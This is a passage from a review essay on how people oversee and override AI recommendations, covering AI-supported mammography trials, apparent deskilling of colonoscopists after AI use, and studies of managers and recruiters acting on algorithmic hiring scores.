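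The German figures also include some easier cases. In ScreenTrustCAD, neither radiologist had flagged the women in the table, and in GEMINI the whole routine process, including any arbitration, had ended without a recall. In Germany, the warning appeared as soon as one radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious, whatever the other thought. The second radiologist might have flagged some of the 204 cancers and sent them to the consensus conference anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in writing that these cancers would otherwise have been missed.

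When the results appeared, nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings concerned women who had cancer. A later diagnosis would not necessarily mean that the readers were wrong to reject the warning. Ductal carcinoma in situ made up 61 of the 204 cancers found through the safety net, and some of these would never have harmed the woman. Eisemann and colleagues point out that the rejected warnings could help to measure this overdiagnosis, because researchers can see what happens to women whose suspicious areas nobody investigated.

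### Overruling a "normal" label

By contrast, the radiologist sees the "normal" label before she opens the examination. If automation bias were strong, she would rarely flag a case with this label. In the group read with AI, 154,891 examinations had the label, and radiologists sent 8,032 of them (5.2%) to the consensus conference. The conference recalled 1,905 women, and the recalls led to 20 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 95 recalls.

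Not all of these were overrides in the full sense. An examination was counted in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI software, and in more than half of these examinations only one did. The other radiologist never saw the AI's label, so they could not knowingly overrule it.

The AI also analysed the control group's examinations but showed nobody the result. It would have labelled 107,164 of them normal, and radiologists sent 5.1% of these to the consensus conference, so the visible label seems to have had hardly any effect on how often radiologists raised a concern. It may have affected which concerns they raised. Among examinations the AI classed as normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the control group. This difference could arise if radiologists looked at labelled images too briefly. They spent a median of 16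 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on examinations without a label or warning. But the evidence is weak, because the comparison rests on 45 cancers in total and the radiologists chose when to use the AI.

That choice biased the whole study. Some radiologists read the examinations labelled normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This left more cancers in the control group's examinations than in the AI group's. The team corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that radiologists were about equally likely to read with either software. After the correction, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were about the same. Many checks supported the result, but a statistical correction for a bias this large is less convincing than random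 assignment.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI labelled normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6% higher. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read. On these figures, human review of the examinations labelled normal found very few additional cancers, while adding a lot of reading and more recalls. It did find 20 women with cancer whose examinations the AI had labelled normal, though, and only this review could have revealed a sudden failure of the software.

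### Letting the AI decide how many people read a scan

In MASAI, the Swedish trial, the AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists read examinations with the highest of ten scores, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk examinations, marks on suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading, so differences between the groups are much easier to attribute to the AI than in Germany.

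Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

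With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Recalls were only slightly more common with AI in the interim figures that Sánchez cites (2.2% of women, compared with 2.0% without it), and the share of false positives was 1.5% in both groups.

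The MASAI trial is the best evidence that radiologists and AI together can do better than radiologists alone in ordinary screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that AI support lets breast imagers raise sensitivity safely and efficiently. AI support may not do so everywhere. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* note that the trial took place in one country, with one AI, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience.

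### Good results without a measure of oversight

MASAI compared screening with and without AI, and the screening with AI found more cancers with less work. The comparison doesn't show whether the radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes, because they could see its score and marks while they read the mammograms.

Several patterns of behaviour could produce the same gain. Radiologists might have followed correct marks on cancers they would otherwise have overlooked. They might have searched harder whenever the score was high, with or without a mark. They might also have dismissed some correct marks but gained more from the ones they accepted. As the British trial of the ImageChecker showed, a single average can hide hundreds of changes in both directions.

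AI support can also change how readily readers flag examinations in general. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. They flagged 59% without AI and 46% with it, closer to the 36% that the AI flagged alone. Their specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%. The high share of cancers had apparently made the readers quick to flag, and an AI calibrated for normal screening made them more selective. Such a shift cannot fully explain the MASAI results, where sensitivity rose and specificity stayed the same. But it shows that readers' results can change a great deal without their getting better at judging the AI's individual recommendations.

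The cases of the roughly 80 women with interval cancers in MASAI's AI group could help show whether a second reader would have made a difference. If the AI gave most of them a low score, the radiologists failed to catch what it missed, and a second reader might have helped. If it marked the cancers and the radiologists dismissed the marks, a second reader might well have dismissed them too, and the remedy would be better marks or better training. The interval cancer rate does not distinguish between these two situations.

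GEMINI and PRAIM come closer to measuring oversight, because both recorded a human decision before anyone saw the AI's flag. They show that AI flags led people to find cancers that people had passed over. They do not yet show how well people catch the AI's errors, because they counted the overrides but could not yet determine which were correct. AIMS could determine this because it used old cases with known outcomes, but its readers were not treating patients. No study in this group has yet combined live decisions, a record of the reader's own opinion and complete follow-up of the women readers chose not to recall.

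Warren and colleagues hope that their findings will inform EDITH, a British trial that will test AI tools in live breast screening. If its researchers record the readers' first opinions, the panels' reasons and the position of every mark the AI makes, they will be able to match each override with later diagnoses. They may also have to decide which flags a panel should be allowed to dismiss. Warren and colleagues raise the option of recalling the AI's most confident cases without arbitration. This would catch some of the cancers that panels now dismiss, provided the AI's confidence is justified, but readers could no longer override the AI in those cases.

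## Polish endoscopists after months of working with AI

The radiologists who overruled AI flags in the breast screening studies had learned to read mammograms without AI. If routine use of AI weakens that ability, which researchers call deskilling, people will gradually correct fewer of the AI's errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) were the first to report signs of deskilling among doctors at work, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared how often Polish doctors found precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after their centres introduced it.

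### Boxes on live video

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. The Polish centres used an AI system made by Olympus. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of the same system, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) explain that a neural network analyses the live video, recognises the shape and structure of polyps, and draws a green box around any suspicious area on the screen.

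Endoscopists miss some polyps that the camera never shows and fail to recognise others that appear on the screen. The AI's box can help only with the second kind. The endoscopist still has to steer the camera over the whole lining, which takes skill whether the AI is on or off.

Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer, so a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. Guidelines set a minimum of 25%, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. Unlike sensitivity, the rate can be calculated without knowing how many patients had adenomas, so it can fall either because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have any.

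### Three months before and three months after

Four centres introduced the AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial called ACCEPT. From then on, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so whether a colonoscopy used AI depended on the date. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

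| Period | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction of AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The main comparison covers the 1,443 patients whose doctors worked without AI. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

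The drop was uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the later unaided colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they were highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the rates at these two centres may have drifted back towards the average. That can explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it does not easily explain the fall in the average of all four.

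### Whether AI caused the drop

Switching the AI on and off by date makes patients examined with it roughly comparable to those examined without it. But the claim about deskilling is based on a comparison between two periods, and much besides exposure to AI changed between them.

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that this extra work, rather than the AI, could have left doctors tired or short of time. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, which took the place of screening ones, so the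 doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the study's count did.

The change in patients is a more serious problem. Patients in the later unaided group were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and endoscopists found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60, compared with 35.6% of older ones. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in 37% of cases, so the team could not fully check whether the waiting-list patients differed in other ways. Sánchez also suggests seasonal variation and general trends over time as possible explanations.

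The results with AI also leave the cause of the decline uncertain. Across all colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, the detection rate was 24.0%, down from 28.4% in the first. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Deskilling could explain the Polish figures if the doctors' own detection fell by more than AI raised it. Anything else that lowered detection throughout the second period, such as patients having fewer adenomas, could also explain them. The study had no comparison group of Polish centres that had not introduced AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

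Among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average number found was almost unchanged (1.91 before and 1.92 after). This fits a change in patients slightly better than less careful searching, which should have lowered the average, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall either, so any drop in detection probably involved smaller growths.

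If AI did cause the drop, many trials may have exaggerated its benefits. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than the rate without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in randomised trials often alternate between working with and without AI, so their unaided results may be worse than if they had never used it. The same could be true of PRAIM, the German breast screening study, where the same radiologists read some examinations with AI and others without it.

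### Lost skill or changed habits

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who come to rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Neither experiment shows what happens when doctors know that no AI will help them, as the Polish endoscopists did on days without it.

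Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may simply have changed their habits. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, was surprised by the result. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, he told an interviewer that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less or examined patients differently. The team did not check whether the drop reversed, and had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

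In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favourably, as skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the boxes may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. However, the Polish study does not support their claim that this reallocation is already happening, because it did not measure where doctors directed their attention.

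A commentary published with the study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori were more cautious in their reply to the letters. They wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials must now determine whether the effect is genuine.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

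Two other studies found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds of finding one after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a drop as large as in the Polish study, where the estimate was 0.69, but not a smaller drop.

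Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The difference in results could also come from which polyps were counted. If the Polish doctors mainly missed very small adenomas, a study that counted only polyps of 5 mm or more would not have found the same loss.

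The Japanese study fits the idea of a temporary effect less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a hospital that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it for three years. Their unaided detection rate did not decline. It improved among doctors who had started at 25% or more and showed no significant change among the others. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI among its authors. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

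Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, draw a less reassuring conclusion from the same data. Doctors found more invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas without AI than with it, so Henry and East suspect that the AI's boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between patients, because the lesions were large and AI mainly helps with small ones. Their figures are hard to assess because they report 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, but their rate of 1.8% without AI would mean about 42 cancers among 2,356 patients.

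There seems to be no comparable study in radiology. Sánchez found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study, but evidently missed the Japanese one. The closest evidence is from 107 American radiologists who read mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection. Their unaided sensitivity was no lower than the average for all unaided readings in that study, so using the software elsewhere did not obviously harm their unaided work. But nobody measured how well they read before they first used it, and the software made so many false marks that they had little reason to stop searching for themselves.

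### Doctors who train with AI

The Polish endoscopists had decades of practice before they used AI. A trainee who has always had AI mark polyps on the screen might never learn to find them without it. Such a trainee would not have lost the skill but failed to acquire it, and a study of experienced doctors cannot show whether this happens.

The little evidence on trainees is fairly encouraging. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists in Kraków who trained with AI and three who trained without it. They examined each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. Those who trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and spent slightly longer inspecting the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues think the first group learned to look more thoroughly because of frequent alerts during training.

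The study included 6,000 patients, but it compared only three doctors with three others and did not assign them to the groups at random. One exceptionally careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the difference. The statistical analysis did not allow for differences between individual doctors, so the reported interval for the gain (2.9 to 7.6 points) is too narrow.

The Norwegian study included seven less experienced endoscopists, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Much of the apparent lasting gain arose because three of the weaker performers did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding these polyps were almost the same after AI as before (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79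 to 1.34). AI helped these doctors while they used it, but did not much improve or clearly harm their unaided detection afterwards.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and also finds better detection with AI. Its priority for future research is how training with AI affects endoscopists' later work without it.

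### Practice without AI

Some lost skills do not matter. Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* quotes Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, who uses the stethoscope as an example. Few doctors today could examine a heart the way doctors did before the stethoscope was invented, and patients are no worse off. But Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, says AI is different because people have to supervise it over the long term. An algorithm trained on past data may perform worse as conditions change, and an endoscopist who can no longer find polyps alone might not notice.

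Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. A letter by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, published alongside theirs, recommends similar sessions and formal competence tests for trainees. Rosenbluth notes that pilots, who use autopilot, already receive special training to keep up their skills.

Neither letter offers evidence that such sessions preserve doctors' skills, and the Polish results give some reason for doubt. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, probably far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule. If AI caused the drop in detection, this much unaided work did not prevent it. Sessions with feedback on missed polyps might work better than only turning off the AI. To test whether regular sessions without AI help, researchers could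 randomly assign endoscopists either to have them or to use AI all the time, then compare the two groups' unaided detection.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This could work for a whole centre but hardly for one doctor, because an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the introduction of AI and another 800 afterwards. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each before and 34 afterwards.

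## Managers who hired against a job test

When readers wrongly overrule an AI's flag on a mammogram, the cancer is usually found later. Employers have no similar follow-up on applicants they reject. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, still learned a good deal about managers' overrides from the records of 15 firms that gave applicants a scored test and let managers hire against it.

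### Green, yellow and red applicants

The workers were hired around 2010. Each did one simple task alone, much like data entry or call centre work. The algorithm was simpler than today's image-reading AI. Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes answering online questions about their skills, personality and likely reactions to situations at work. A testing company had worked out which answers were associated with doing well in the job, especially staying in it. Its software rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

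The managers were recruiters, who generally did not supervise the people they hired. They knew the colour as well as what they had learned from résumés and interviews. Their firms encouraged them to use the test, and some firms had policies against hiring low scorers, but managers kept a lot of freedom.

Hoffman and colleagues judged hires by how long they stayed, the only outcome that every firm recorded. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, half had stayed no more than 99 days and one in six had left within about a month. The first several weeks were paid training, so someone who left that early had cost the firm wages and produced very little.

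Firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which let the team separate its effect from general trends. Workers hired with the test available stayed just over 25% longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to last a year. These firms had chosen to buy the test, so others might gain less. But the colours clearly contained useful information, and at least some managers used it.

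### Counting exceptions

A manager makes an exception when she hires a yellow applicant and leaves a green one unhired, or hires a red applicant and leaves a yellow or green one unhired. The team counted these within a pool, meaning everyone a manager was considering for one location in one month, on average 260 people. Taking a yellow applicant ahead of 100 greens goes against the test more than taking one ahead of a single green, so the count covers every such pair:

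exceptions = yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens and yellows not hired).

The exception rate is the number of exceptions a manager made divided by the most she could have made while hiring the same number of people from that pool. Suppose she hires four people from a pool of five greens, three yellows and two reds. The most exceptions she could make is 22, by hiring both reds and two yellows. If she hires three greens and one yellow, she passes over two greens for the yellow, so her exception rate is 2/22, or 9%. If she hires two greens, a yellow and a red, her rate is 8/22, or 36%, about what she would get by choosing at random.

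The average rate was 22%. Because it counts pairs of applicants, it does not mean that managers rejected 22% of the test's recommendations.

A single applicant pool can be misleading, because a manager may be right to hire yellows in a month when the greens happen to be weak, and her hires will still leave sooner than usual. The team therefore averaged each manager's exceptions over all her pools (a mean of 18 per manager). It also compared managers at the same location, because an unpleasant workplace might both attract careless managers and lose workers quickly. The fullest analysis adjusted for local unemployment and for each pool's size, mix of colours and share of applicants hired.

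### The case for letting managers decide

A manager who has interviewed an applicant may know things that the test missed. For example, an applicant the test rated yellow might have a good explanation for an odd work history, or speak unusually clearly on the phone. Economists call this private information, and it is the main argument for giving managers discretion. But the employer cannot easily verify it, so a manager who likes people from her old school can justify hiring one by saying that the applicant interviewed well.

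Hoffman and colleagues describe a manager's payoff from hiring someone as

(1 − k) × a + k × b,

where a is the worker's value to the firm and b is anything else that attracts the manager. The weight k measures her bias, which here includes honest mistakes such as overconfidence in her ability to read people. If k is zero, she hires against the test only when her own impression gives her good reason to, so her exceptions improve the firm's hires. If k is high, she makes many exceptions for reasons that have nothing to do with the job.

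Well-informed and biased managers both make many exceptions, but their results should differ. If managers made exceptions only because of good private information, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

Managers who hired against the test more often hired people who left sooner. Workers stayed about 6% less for each standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) in their manager's exception rate, which is how often the manager hired against the test. Given the standard error, the difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. The same pattern appeared across locations, with a larger effect. Introducing the test lengthened tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

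This is good evidence that bias or error lay behind many exceptions. The managers may still have had useful knowledge but lost more through bias than they gained from that knowledge. Even the managers with better results made some exceptions, so the evidence does not show that firms should forbid them altogether. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit exceptions, especially for managers who make many, or give managers more feedback about how their hires turned out. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones, and that private information may be more useful in skilled jobs.

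### Whether tenure was a fair test

Judging hires by how long they stay favours the algorithm, because the testing company built it largely to predict who would quit. Managers might have been looking for something else, such as people who work fast.

For 62,427 workers at six of the firms, the team also had output per hour, such as the number of calls a worker handled. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data rule out all but a trivial gain. So managers do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for speed. The colours did not predict speed either, so the test beat the managers at predicting tenure but had no evident advantage on output. The team did not analyse the quality of the work, so the study would have missed any skill managers had at choosing polite or accurate workers.

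Managers may also have had goals that the records leave out, so some of what the model counts as bias could be something the firm wanted. According to the testing company, recruiters always had targets for filling places, for example 20 new workers by 1 March. A yellow applicant who can start on Monday may then be worth more than a green one who must give a month's notice. The study had no data on race, sex or age, so it cannot show whether managers favoured particular groups or were trying to hire a more varied workforce.

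The records show who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The results held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where it is less likely that every green applicant refused. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though they must account for some of the apparent exceptions.

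### Applicants whose performance nobody sees

The deeper difficulty is that an outcome, or "label", exists only for people who were selected, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. When a manager rejects a green applicant, she may have avoided a bad hire or lost a good one, and the firm cannot tell which from its records.

The problem also distorts comparisons among the people managers hire. Among workers who had left, yellows had stayed 110 days on average and greens 122. But if managers have any useful private information, the yellows they hired were better than typical yellows, so the true gap between the colours is wider than 12 days.

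Hoffman and colleagues found a partial solution in the timing of hires. Some green applicants whom a manager passed over one month were hired in a later month, so their tenure is on record. If the manager had good reasons for preferring a yellow applicant, that person should have stayed longer than the passed-over green applicant. The passed-over greens instead stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was clearer when managers had hired a red applicant first, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

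Exceptions for red applicants therefore look like mistakes on average, while exceptions for yellow applicants did little measurable harm. However, the comparison only includes passed-over applicants whom a manager later hired, and those who were never hired may have been worse.

Another approach is to follow rejected applicants into other jobs. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment, tracked applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted their success in employment substantially better than human recruiters did. This approach provides many of the missing outcomes, although applicants who do well elsewhere might not have suited the employer that rejected them.

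### Interviewing people whom the screeners would have rejected

The most direct solution is to select some of the rejected people anyway. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a large company that did this when hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on past résumés to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged about 800 candidates with at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company automatically gave interviews to a random half of them. Its human screeners assessed the other half as usual, without knowing the algorithm's choice. Candidates from both groups faced the same interviewers, who did not know how anyone had been selected.

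Screeners working alone approved about 50% of the flagged candidates, and about 20% of the candidates withdrew. The algorithm selected the remaining 30% for interviews but the screeners did not, most often because the candidates seemed to lack qualifications. Thirty-seven per cent of this group passed their interviews, and 87% of those who received an offer accepted it.

Cowgill reports that candidates whom the algorithm chose and the screeners rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interview than candidates whom both had chosen. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added or deleted. By these figures, rejecting candidates the algorithm had flagged did not raise the quality of the people interviewed. The estimates rest on few people, though. Thirty per cent of the 400 automatic interviews is about 120, which would yield only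 about 40 hires.

The screeners also had less to contribute than the managers in the job-test study. They had not met the candidates and were reading the same résumés as the algorithm, so it is hard to argue that they knew something the algorithm did not.

In another part of the experiment, before giving their own opinion, screeners learned that the algorithm had recommended the candidate. They agreed with it in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they judged blind (both figures exclude withdrawals), although they had heard nothing about how it worked or how well it performed. Deferring made little difference, because these candidates were getting an interview anyway. It was also reasonable, since the screeners' ratings did not help predict who would pass once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. But the same willingness to agree could have led them to accept a bad recommendation.

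Cowgill's paper is an unfinished draft with blanks in place of some results. Cowgill writes in one passage that the company hid the algorithm's role from its recruiting staff and in another that screeners were told what the algorithm chose, without explaining how both can be true. The exact figures therefore call for caution.

Selective labels also affected the algorithm. Its training data counted everyone without an offer as a failure, including people whom screeners had never let interview. If screeners had consistently rejected graduates of little-known colleges, the algorithm would have learned to reject them too. Cowgill argues that it avoided this because the screeners were inconsistent. They occasionally let such candidates through, and those candidates did well enough for the algorithm to pick up the pattern. The gains came mainly from people without elite degrees, referrals or previous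 experience.

### When AI conducts the interview

Newer systems can gather information that only the recruiter used to have. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines, handled by the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned a human recruiter or an AI voice agent as their interviewer, or could choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardised test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment AI, gives 53,660 as the number of applications in the direct comparison of AI with human interviewers.

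After AI interviews, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% after human interviews. Applicants in the AI group were 17% more likely to get the job and stay at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted worse results from AI. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

The AI in the experiment interviewed applicants but recommended nobody, so recruiters had no advice to override. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed than to those they had interviewed themselves. But when deciding on offers for the applicants the AI had interviewed, they gave the interview scores less weight and relied more on the language test.

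Recruiters may have trusted the AI's interviews less. They may also have been less sure of impressions from interviews they hadn't conducted, whereas they had conducted every human interview they reviewed. The experiment changed both who conducted the interview and whether the recruiter was present, so it cannot separate these explanations. As in Hoffman's study, hires stayed longer when recruiters relied more on the test, but the AI also covered more topics in its interviews, which could by itself explain the improvement.

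Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. In a separate experiment, however, recruiters put in less effort when their AI was better. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

Other field experiments give the recruiter an AI's actual assessment. Mallory Avery of Monash University and co-authors found that showing evaluators applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in their ratings that had disadvantaged women. Evaluators evidently adjusted to the scores, but this does not show that they caught any of the AI's errors. *Better Together* (2025) describes a design that isolates the effect of seeing the AI's assessment. All 1,108 candidates for four real jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers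 then varied whether recruiters saw the AI's report. To study overrides this way, researchers would also need a record of which candidates each recruiter considered and passed over. The logs of a Danish job portal provide such a record.

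## Recruiters who worked less when the AI was better

Unlike the recruiters in the Philippine study, those in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* had AI recommendations to check. Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the recommendations and recorded how much work the recruiters put into each application. He expected recruiters with a better AI to work less, perhaps so much less that they would make worse choices than those with a weaker AI.

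### Forty-four applications each

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters with at least a year's experience through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, with no limit on the number of invitations. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew everyone's maths score and could mark each decision right or wrong, including rejections.

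He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right in about 75% of cases, one that was right in about 85%, one that was almost always right, or no AI. He told those with an AI how accurate it was in the instructions. The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers wrote algorithms to predict maths ability. The 85% version was the best of these, and the 75% version combined two middling ones. The third "AI" simply reported the right answer.

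The recruiters assessed four applications alone and eight with their AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. They got no feedback on the other 32 applications, and the main results cover only those 32. Dell'Acqua paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. They had to click a button to read any section of a CV, so he could count their clicks as well as measure their time.

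| Advice | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| AI right in 75% of cases | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| AI right in 85% of cases | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| AI almost always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The table adds the paper's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

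Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to be chance. The differences in clicks were small and could be chance. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI made people work more than they would have alone, rather than the better AI making them work less.

The extra work hardly changed the share of right decisions. The gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the weaker AI led to better results rests on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence on a ten-point scale. Recruiters scored 7.4 with the 75% AI and 7.2 with the 85% AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Since the two groups were right about equally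 often, much of this advantage probably came from being more confident when right or less confident when wrong, which matters less to an employer than who gets an interview.

### Recruiters who overrode too much

Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. They lost more than ten points by intervening.

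The follow rate and the accuracy together imply that these recruiters overrode about half of the AI's errors and 22% of its right recommendations. They were therefore 2.4 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but with an AI that has a 15% error rate, overrides improve accuracy only if that ratio is above 5.7. Recruiters with the almost perfect AI rejected about one recommendation in seven, although they were told that more than 99% were right and their bonus depended on accuracy. On the simple yes-or-no decisions, under-reliance reduced accuracy more than inattention did in both groups.

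For the AI that was 75% accurate, the same arithmetic implies that recruiters caught about 95% of its errors but rejected 31% of its correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time alone. These breakdowns are rough, because the follow rates are regression estimates and Dell'Acqua may have counted "following" in a way that does not quite match the final decision.

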